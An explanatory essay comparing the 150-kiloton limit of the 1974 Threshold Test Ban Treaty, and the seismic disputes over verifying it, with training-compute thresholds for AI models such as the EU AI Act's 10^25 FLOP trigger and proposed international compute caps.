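# Nuclear yield limits and AI training-compute limits: why one kept its meaning and the other erodes

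## What do a kiloton limit and a training-compute limit each measure?

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. More recently, lawmakers and treaty drafters have set thresholds for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Both kinds of limit apply a number to a single event, either a test explosion or a training run. The two governments never had to change the 150-kiloton figure, but a compute threshold becomes outdated much faster because AI developers find ways each year to reach the same capability with less arithmetic. Much of the difference comes from what the two numbers measure.

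### Yield and the kiloton

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy its explosion releases. *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, a reference page of the Atomic Archive, explains that yield is usually expressed as an amount of TNT, so a one-kiloton weapon releases as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook, Glasstone and Dolan (1977) define the kiloton as exactly one trillion (10^12) calories, or about 4.2 × 10^12 joules. The treaty limit is therefore a quantity of energy, roughly 6.3 × 10^14 joules.

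The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) puts 150 kilotons at about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Castle Bravo, the most powerful American test, released 15,000 kilotons in 1954, a hundred times the later 150-kiloton limit.

Yield measures the energy of an explosion exactly, but it is a rougher measure of the harm. Damage grows more slowly than yield. Under the cube root law, the distance at which a given blast effect occurs grows with the cube root of the energy, so an explosion must be eight times as large to do the same damage twice as far away. A 150-kiloton explosion carries a given blast effect only a little over twice as far as a 15-kiloton one. Analysts who compare whole weapons systems therefore use an adjusted unit, the equivalent megaton, instead of raw yield. Glasstone and Dolan also warn that two weapons of different design can have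 the same yield and markedly different effects.

### FLOP and the training run

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. Most of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point notation, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the model.

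That total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the speed of the car. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chip-weeks, for example 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. In practice it would take more, since chips in a large cluster rarely sustain their rated speed.

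Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training is the main run, in which the model acquires its general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. A single inference takes very little compute compared with training. For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, Pistillo and colleagues cite 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for one inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. Over hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can use far more compute in total than the training run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found that every regime attaches its duties to training compute and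 none attaches any to inference.

Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of development count toward the limit. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, counts all the compute used to enhance a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They note that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so requiring a measurement each time would be a heavy burden and provide little information. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their 1% figure dates from 2024, before the large reinforcement-learning runs used for later models. There is no agreed standard, and the counting rule can decide whether the law applies to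 a model near the limit.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, it counts only the parameters used.

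GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the figure Pistillo and colleagues cite and is about 3% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the official guidance on the Act gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the same number the formula yields.

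Anyone who lacks those details can start from the hardware. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines allow both methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the chips. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. In one example reported by PPC Land, a model with only one billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly half the H100's rated peak. The total is also nearly nine times that of the 3.8-billion-parameter model, so a smaller model can take more compute to train. Under the formula, this total would imply more than 100 trillion training tokens, far more than developers usually report, so the hardware count probably includes work that the formula leaves out.

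### Caps and triggers, events and stocks

The 1974 treaty sets a cap by barring each party from carrying out any weapon test above 150 kilotons. The EU AI Act sets a trigger, meaning that developers may exceed the threshold, but doing so brings additional duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the system against theft and report serious incidents. In the United States the usual trigger is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in state laws and in an earlier federal order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this figure as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny.

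Caps on training exist so far only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name thresholds, and their caps on total training compute vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

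All these numbers apply to one event at a time, and an event cap by itself doesn't limit how many events take place. The 1974 treaty obliges each side to keep its tests "to a minimum" but gives no figure, and a developer under a 10^24 cap could complete any number of runs just below it. A stock limit caps what a party possesses. The 1991 START treaty, for example, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. Scher and colleagues add a stock limit to their event cap, under which nobody may gather more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

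| Source of the limit | Number | Applies to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 treaty | 150 kilotons | one underground weapon test | event cap |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | training of one model | trigger |
| US state laws | 10^26 FLOP | training of one model | trigger |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | one training run | event cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | one training run | trigger |
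| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100 chips | chips gathered outside monitored sites | stock limit |

### An effect and an input

Yield is the energy an explosion releases. If a weapon designer gets more energy from the same plutonium, the extra energy adds to the yield and counts against the limit. The treaty parties therefore did not need to know how the device worked.

FLOP measure what goes into a training run. The nuclear counterpart would be a limit on the mass of fissile material in a bomb, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The explosion possible under such a limit would have depended heavily on technique, because better engineering could have produced a larger one from the permitted amount. Glasstone and Dolan define the critical mass as the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction under specified conditions, which include its purity, density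 and shape and the reflector around it. An implosion weapon starts with less than a critical mass and compresses it until it is more than critical.

Training compute has the same weakness. Regulators care about the harm a model might do, and Heim and Koessler connect compute to that harm in three steps: more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error during training), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these links is exact, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The relationship between compute and loss also holds only for a given model design and training method. When researchers improve the method, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. People who favour compute limits accept this. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap they propose to be more capable, "potentially much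 more", by the time an agreement takes effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a compute threshold as the basis of a pause in AI development, concedes that better techniques would soon make any fixed number outdated.

Yield, like training compute, is an imperfect proxy for harm, as the equivalent megaton shows. The two measures differ in their stability. The cube root law relates yield to blast today just as it did in 1974, and a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy however the weapon is designed, whereas better training methods can make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable.

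### Why regulators count compute all the same

Large training runs tie up thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so developers work out the compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. The EU AI Act relies on this. Pistillo and colleagues point out that, according to one of its recitals, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. By contrast, nobody can reliably test what a model can do until it exists. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission could have listed particular tasks or capabilities in its guidelines but preferred a single number that developers can estimate.

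Outsiders can in principle check training compute. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hour, and they can estimate the total from the hours and the type of chip without seeing the customer's data or code. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is detectable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that it comes from a concentrated chip industry, a combination the paper compares to uranium enrichment. In practice, regulators currently depend largely on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming that a developer's reported compute is accurate, or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run.

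The cost of a training run also rises with its compute, so a compute threshold keeps small companies and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the final training run of a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about $7 million in rented chips, and that of a 10^26 FLOP model about $70 million. The link between compute and cost also weakens over time. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling roughly every two years, which brings a fixed threshold within reach of more developers.

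With the techniques available at any given time, a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Test scores are easier to manipulate than compute, because a company can train a model to do well or badly on a known test with little change in what it can actually do.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, with tests of those models then determining which safeguards to require. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same view. A filter can tolerate some error, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. A cap can tolerate less, because it prevents any run that would exceed it, leaving no model to test.

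## Why did the 150-kiloton limit keep its meaning for decades?

For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of testing above 150 kilotons, based on faulty estimates of the size of Soviet explosions. Neither side disputed what 150 kilotons meant, and once scientists had corrected the estimates, the limit applied as it had in 1974.

### How the negotiators arrived at 150

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty at their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974. Both had hoped for a larger agreement on strategic weapons, but neither had agreed with his own government on which forces to keep. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), they could finish a limit on testing in time for the summit.

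The American figure for the limit doubled before the Soviet side replied. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US agency responsible for such treaties, recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, so he raised the proposal to that number.

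Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so van der Vink and Paine doubt that verification decided the choice. They think the US government most likely settled on 150 because it would interfere least with the American weapons programme. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing large weapons. Large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, and the alternative site on Amchitka Island in Alaska raised political and environmental problems. The Soviet Union could presumably have kept using Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic island where American analysts thought it had tested explosions of up to about 3,000 kilotons. There is no physical threshold at 150 kilotons, and a limit of 75 or 100 would have kept its meaning just as well.

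The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, which gave the two governments time to negotiate the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. That treaty set the same 150-kiloton limit for single explosions used in work such as excavation, and a combined limit of 1,500 kilotons for a group set off together. Without it, either side could have tested a larger weapon by claiming that the explosion was for engineering.

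The negotiators also allowed for mistakes, in what became known as the "whoops" clause. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a device meant to stay just under the limit may exceed it. Under an understanding that went to the US Senate with the treaties, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them (quoted in US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, 1988).

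Ratification took another fourteen years. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests instead. President Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and argued that the US could not verify this one well enough. The United States and the Soviet Union still declared that they were complying, and international law obliged them not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. Between 1976 and ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

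### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. It vaporises the nearby rock, and the expanding gas drives a shock wave outward. The shock wave crushes the rock at first, but weakens as it spreads and eventually becomes seismic waves like those of an earthquake. These waves typically carry less than 5% of the explosion's energy (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*), yet instruments thousands of kilometres away can record them. In the 1970s the United States had no stations inside the Soviet Union, so it had to rely on these distant instruments.

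Seismologists begin with the P wave, a compression wave that usually arrives first. At each station, they divide the height of the wave's largest swing by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm, and add a correction for the distance travelled. This gives the explosion's magnitude at that station. Readings from individual stations typically scatter by 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude unit, so they average many readings. Correcting for the geology under each station reduces the scatter to between 0.1 and 0.15.

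They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

Analysts estimate the constants *a* and *b* from past explosions of known yield. *a* reflects how well the local rock takes up and transmits the waves, and *b* is the rate at which magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield. American analysts derived their constants from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government classified the values it used, but the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a pair for Nevada, *a* = 3.87 and *b* = 0.86. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. With these constants, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by about 30%.

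The Nevada curve does not fit explosions in the Soviet Union. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's strength. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. An explosion of a given yield therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and uses 0.35 to calculate Soviet yields.

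Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons. The base-10 logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, and the calculation runs as follows:

- Expected magnitude in Nevada: 3.87 + 0.86 × 2.176 = 5.74
- Expected magnitude in Kazakhstan: 5.74 + 0.35 = 6.09
- Yield of the Soviet test if an analyst uses the Nevada curve: (6.09 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.58, and 10^2.58 is about 380 kilotons

A legal test thus appears to be two and a half times the limit. The size of the error depends on the constants. With a different pair of curves, one fitted to each site (*a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Kazakhstan, 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada), the same test appears to be about 470 kilotons, more than three times its true yield.

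American scientists had known of this effect since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on Amchitka, where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

### The accusations of cheating

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference between the sites. To avoid underestimating any Soviet explosion, the panel recommended only about half the correction estimated from the seismic data, so legal tests near the limit could still look illegal. In the example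 above, with half of the 0.35 correction, a 150-kiloton test would still look like a test of about 240 kilotons.

From 1981 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. People who suspected cheating pointed to the high seismic magnitudes of Soviet tests and to a marked increase, around 1978, in the size of the largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site. If the Soviet Union had already been testing up to the limit, the later tests must have exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported other possible explanations. The same site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

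A single estimate could not settle whether a country had exceeded the limit, because even an unbiased method will put about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons above 150. Seismologists therefore studied the whole record. With a correction somewhat below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. All the estimates lay within the scatter expected if neither country had exceeded 150 kilotons.

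The largest Soviet tests gave the same impression. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used the 0.35 correction to estimate the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986. From P waves alone, the average was 153 kilotons. Surface waves travel near the top of the Earth and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Including them where possible lowered the average to 150 kilotons and the highest single estimate from 176 to 161.

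Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, carried out statistical studies and told the Senate in 1987 that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing a yield limit and that its tests were consistent with 150 kilotons. This finding is more persuasive because a weapons laboratory had little reason to defend Soviet conduct. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to account properly for the geology of the American and Soviet test sites.

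### How uncertain were the estimates?

The Reagan administration also argued that seismic estimates were too imprecise to enforce the limit. Officials put the uncertainty at "a factor of 2", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have had a yield as high as 300. That wording made successful cheating sound likely, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would register as 150 or less was below one in 40. The chance that two such explosions in a row would both register that low was about one in 1,600.

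A cheating government also could not control whether measurement error made its test look larger or smaller. A 300-kiloton test was as likely to register too high as too low, and might have looked like 450 kilotons. Each additional test above the limit raised the risk that at least one would look like an unmistakable violation.

The factor of 2 was also larger than it needed to be, because it came from P waves alone. Other kinds of wave have largely independent random errors, so combining them with P waves reduces the uncertainty. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Three methods with a factor of 2 each give a combined factor of about 1.5.

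Unlike averaging, calibration can remove an error that is the same every time, such as the one caused by the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan. If scientists know the true yield of a few explosions at a site, they can fit the constants to that site. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combining wave types would reduce the uncertainty for large Soviet tests to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibration would reduce it to 1.3, as good as seismic estimates at the Nevada site. With a factor of 1.3, 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. Calibration also improves estimates of past explosions, since analysts can apply the new constants to old recordings.

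U.S. administrations differed on how much error they would accept in yield estimates. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of 2 adequate at 90% confidence, or about 2.5 at the 95% level used later. They reasoned that the monitoring network would catch sustained testing above the limit, and that an occasional undetected breach would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for the measuring method it was promoting.

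### Measuring at the test site

That method was hydrodynamic measurement, which works because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same rock. In the American version, called CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Equipment at the surface records the shortening over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled at each moment. Analysts then estimate the yield from this motion and the properties of the rock.

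The Reagan administration predicted that hydrodynamic yield estimates would have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, provided the rock resembled rock in which the United States had already tested. Supporters called the method "direct", but Lamb objects that hydrodynamic and seismic methods both infer the yield from a signal that has passed through rock, and that both can suffer from systematic error. Van der Vink and Paine report that, for a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the explosion and the cable by one metre changes the hydrodynamic estimate by about 50 kilotons.

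The yield estimate also depends on which data analysts use. Piledriver, an American explosion in granite, had a known yield of 62 kilotons. Analysts got an average of 110 kilotons when they used 4.5 milliseconds of data and weighted it all equally. A narrower selection gave 60 kilotons, but they needed experience of earlier tests in similar rock to know which data to select.

CORRTEX also works only when the host country announces a test in advance and lets foreign scientists drill beside it. It cannot detect a secret explosion, so it is useless for enforcing a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine believe the administration promoted it partly for that reason, to delay such a ban. Neither was a neutral observer, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic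 stations near the Soviet test site. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department. He wrote in 1988 that people in the government who hoped to slow further test restrictions regarded the method's limitations "as virtues".

The United States and the Soviet Union tried out measuring each other's nuclear tests in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The agreement required each explosion to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

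The Nevada results embarrassed the method's promoters. The *Washington Post* reported that two CORRTEX measurements had given about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of remote measurement that American officials had called unreliable, had put the same explosion at 140 kilotons. The US government said the test was legal, and it probably was. The difference between 140 and 163 is well within a factor of 1.3. American officials were now asking for the allowance for measurement error that they had been reluctant to make for Soviet tests.

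The experiment also supported the seismologists' correction for the two sites. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a later review, found that the results agreed with earlier estimates of the difference between the sites. The two governments had not published the exact yields, so the review had to assume that both explosions fell within the agreed range. Better evidence came later, when Russia announced yields for Soviet tests. By 1997, according to the National Academies, yields at the major test sites were known and the curves for medium-sized explosions were well established. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses (2020)*, a conference presentation, re-analysed recordings from the Kazakhstan site and found a remarkably good fit to the yields Russia announced.

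### What the scientists could correct

Each explosion had a fixed yield. Seismologists' estimates of it could be wrong, but better data brought them closer to the right answer. The definition of yield is slightly ambiguous because it counts only the energy released promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "promptly". Neutrons from the device also release some energy in the surrounding ground. American and Soviet figures for the same explosion might therefore differ slightly, but weapon designers cannot use that ambiguity to get steadily more energy out of a permitted test. They could still develop new weapons under the limit, but better designs did not change how much energy 150 kilotons represents. By contrast, even a perfect count of FLOP would not restore the link between a compute threshold and the level of capability that lawmakers had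 in mind when they chose it.

### The 1990 protocol and the treaty today

The two governments kept the 150-kiloton limit and rewrote the rules for checking it. A new verification protocol, signed in 1990, let each side take on-site hydrodynamic measurements of the other's tests with yields of 50 kilotons or more. For the same tests, each side could also record seismic waves at three named stations in the other's country. These stations were close enough to pick up Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and are less sensitive than P waves to differences between test sites. Seismologists could calibrate the Lg readings with a few on-site measurements, then use Lg readings to estimate the yields of later tests.

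The US Senate unanimously approved ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. In 1992 the US Congress suspended American testing as well.

The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice to end it at least six months before the current period expires. Neither government appears to have given notice, so the 150-kiloton limit still seems to be legally binding on the United States and Russia, the Soviet Union's successor. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests would supersede the limit but has not entered into force. In practice, the limit applied to actual nuclear tests for only about sixteen years, from 1976 to 1992.

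## What did the yield limit leave unconstrained?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing nuclear weapons while the 150-kiloton limit on tests was in place. In its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the testing treaties "have not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs". The limit applied to test explosions, and neither country had promised to keep its weapons below 150 kilotons or to stop designing new ones.

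### Warheads larger than any permitted test

The American W88 warhead entered service on Trident submarines around 1990. Public estimates put its yield at more than 450 kilotons, about three times the treaty's limit for a test.

Designers could develop such a weapon because a modern strategic warhead releases its energy in two stages, with one explosion setting off a much larger one. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that the first stage of an American warhead typically yields less than 15 kilotons, so designers could test it at full strength and stay far below the limit. They could test the complete warhead only at reduced yield, so they predicted its full yield using calculations and data from larger explosions before 1976.

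American tests between 1980 and 1984 fit this account. Many had yields between 5 and 15 kilotons, and von Hippel and colleagues think most of these were tests of first stages. They attribute another peak at higher yields to the treaty.

Large older weapons also stayed in service. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council gave an example at a 1988 panel discussion, published as van der Vink, Barker and Cochran's *Nuclear Testing*. He noted that the United States still relied on the B-53, a bomb of about 10,000 kilotons that it could no longer test at full yield. Robert Barker, a senior Defense Department official, replied that Cochran could not know whether the government had tested the B-53 at a reduced yield, and declined to say whether it had. Barker also said the government had accepted the 150-kiloton limit because it believed it could keep the existing stockpile reliable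 at that level, or at one "not much lower".

The limit forced designers to accept more uncertainty about any large new warhead, but it seems to have interfered little with the American weapons programme, as officials had probably intended.

### Proposals for a lower limit

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for American tests above 1 kiloton, provided the Soviet Union observed the same limit and cooperated on monitoring. Negotiators from the House and Senate later dropped the measure. The House attached it to another bill in May 1987, and a Senate version that year would have also allowed a small quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

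Von Hippel and colleagues identified two physical thresholds at lower yields. Designers usually could not test the first stage of a strategic warhead at full strength below about 10 kilotons, and could not properly test it at all below about 1 kiloton. A strict 1-kiloton limit would therefore prevent new types of weapon with yields above a few kilotons. They also considered allowing about one test a year between 5 and 15 kilotons to check existing warheads. A government might use that quota for new weapons instead, but progress would be slow because certifying even a modest improvement took about ten tests.

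Cochran thought a 10-kiloton limit would stop little except new high-yield designs and that its main effect would be political. The table compares the options as people saw them in the late 1980s.

| Limit | What it would have stopped | What it would have left | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | new high-yield strategic designs | tests of many first stages and smaller weapons | reliable from outside the country |
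| 1 kiloton | new types above a few kilotons | very small weapons, physics research | uncertain, even with stations inside the country |
| zero | all explosive tests | simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion | no certainty for very small explosions |

Warhead reliability was a major argument against lower limits. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore wrote in 1986 that more than a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had run into reliability problems, and that nuclear tests had helped to find or correct three-quarters of these. Von Hippel and colleagues replied that the government had justified only eight tests between 1970 and 1985 by the need to correct defects. They guessed that a similar number had served to find out how serious a defect was, which would make about one reliability test a year out of roughly 20 tests. Inspectors found most problems by taking warheads apart.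 Two former weapon designers, Jack Rosengren and Ray Kidder, disagreed about what the known cases proved, and outsiders could not settle the matter because much of the evidence was secret.

Barker himself said that keeping existing weapons reliable was "but a small part" of the reason for testing. New missiles and bombers exposed warheads to different temperatures and vibrations, so the laboratories had to adapt the designs. Cochran replied that nobody redesigns astronauts to suit a new spacecraft, and that engineers could likewise build a missile to protect an existing warhead. He pointed out that the administration had opposed the Senate bill even though it allowed a few reliability tests. Paul Robinson of the Los Alamos laboratory had told Congress in 1985 that a complete ban would stop the United States from developing weapons against new kinds of Soviet targets, such as deeply buried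 command posts and mobile missiles.

By then the two sides largely agreed that a low limit would hold back new weapons, but they disagreed about whether that was desirable. Robinson and Barker believed that new weapons strengthened deterrence. According to von Hippel and colleagues, supporters of a ban thought that a tenth of the existing survivable arsenals would provide most of the deterrence available. They also feared that weapons built to destroy the other side's nuclear forces would give both governments a reason to strike first in a crisis.

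The need for verification narrowed the choice of limit, because monitoring was less reliable at the low yields where a limit would restrict designers most. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that this can make the seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. It considered decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly build a large enough cavity. From 1 or 2 kilotons up to 10, a determined country might be able to do it in a salt deposit. Most experts believed that a good network of stations inside the Soviet Union, with restrictions on large chemical explosions, could monitor a limit of around 5 kilotons, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10.

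Below 1 or 2 kilotons, seismologists might still detect a muffled test but could not confidently tell it from a mining blast or a small earthquake. Cochran estimated that about 20 industrial explosions in the Soviet Union would resemble a muffled 5-kiloton test, while about 1,000 would resemble a muffled 1-kiloton test, not counting earthquakes. Yield estimates are also less certain for small explosions, so a low limit could have produced more disputes like those over the 150-kiloton limit.

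### What does a ban at zero prohibit?

The next treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size rather than setting a lower yield limit. Schneider (2026), a former Defense Department official who supports renewed testing, writes in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the department favoured a limit of 500 tons, or half a kiloton, in 1993. The Clinton administration decided in 1995 to seek a limit of zero instead. The treaty has 187 signatories but can't enter into force until nine more of the 44 states it names have ratified it. The nine include the United States and China, which have only signed, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

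The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The US State Department maintains that every negotiating party understood the ban to cover tests with any nuclear yield. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes the shared understanding more precisely, as a ban on explosions that produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Under that rule, scientists may run subcritical experiments, which study how plutonium behaves under the shock of conventional explosives without starting such a reaction.

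Hydronuclear tests, which start a chain reaction but release very little nuclear energy, have caused most of the dispute. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the United States historically used the term for yields below the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT, and Russia for yields up to 100 kilograms. Neither government always counted these as nuclear tests. American laboratories carried out 46 during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, mainly to check that warheads would not explode in an accident, and President Dwight Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapon tests. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 over several decades.

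Schneider cites declassified American intelligence reports from 1999, in which the Russian nuclear official Viktor Mikhailov defended hydronuclear experiments as a way to continue warhead work within the treaty. The State Department nevertheless concluded in 2011 that Russia accepted a zero-yield ban. No known remote method can detect a hydronuclear test inside a suitable container, and even inspectors at the site might mistake it for a permitted subcritical one. The two governments can therefore disagree about whether a permitted experiment or a nuclear test took place, whereas under the 150-kiloton limit they argued about measurements of explosions that everyone knew had occurred.

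### Simulation and hidden tests

The ban also permits computer modelling and laser fusion experiments. The US government combines such methods with inspections of existing warheads in a programme called stockpile stewardship. The National Research Council found that by 2012 the established nuclear powers had maintained their arsenals without explosive tests, and that Russia and China had modernised theirs.

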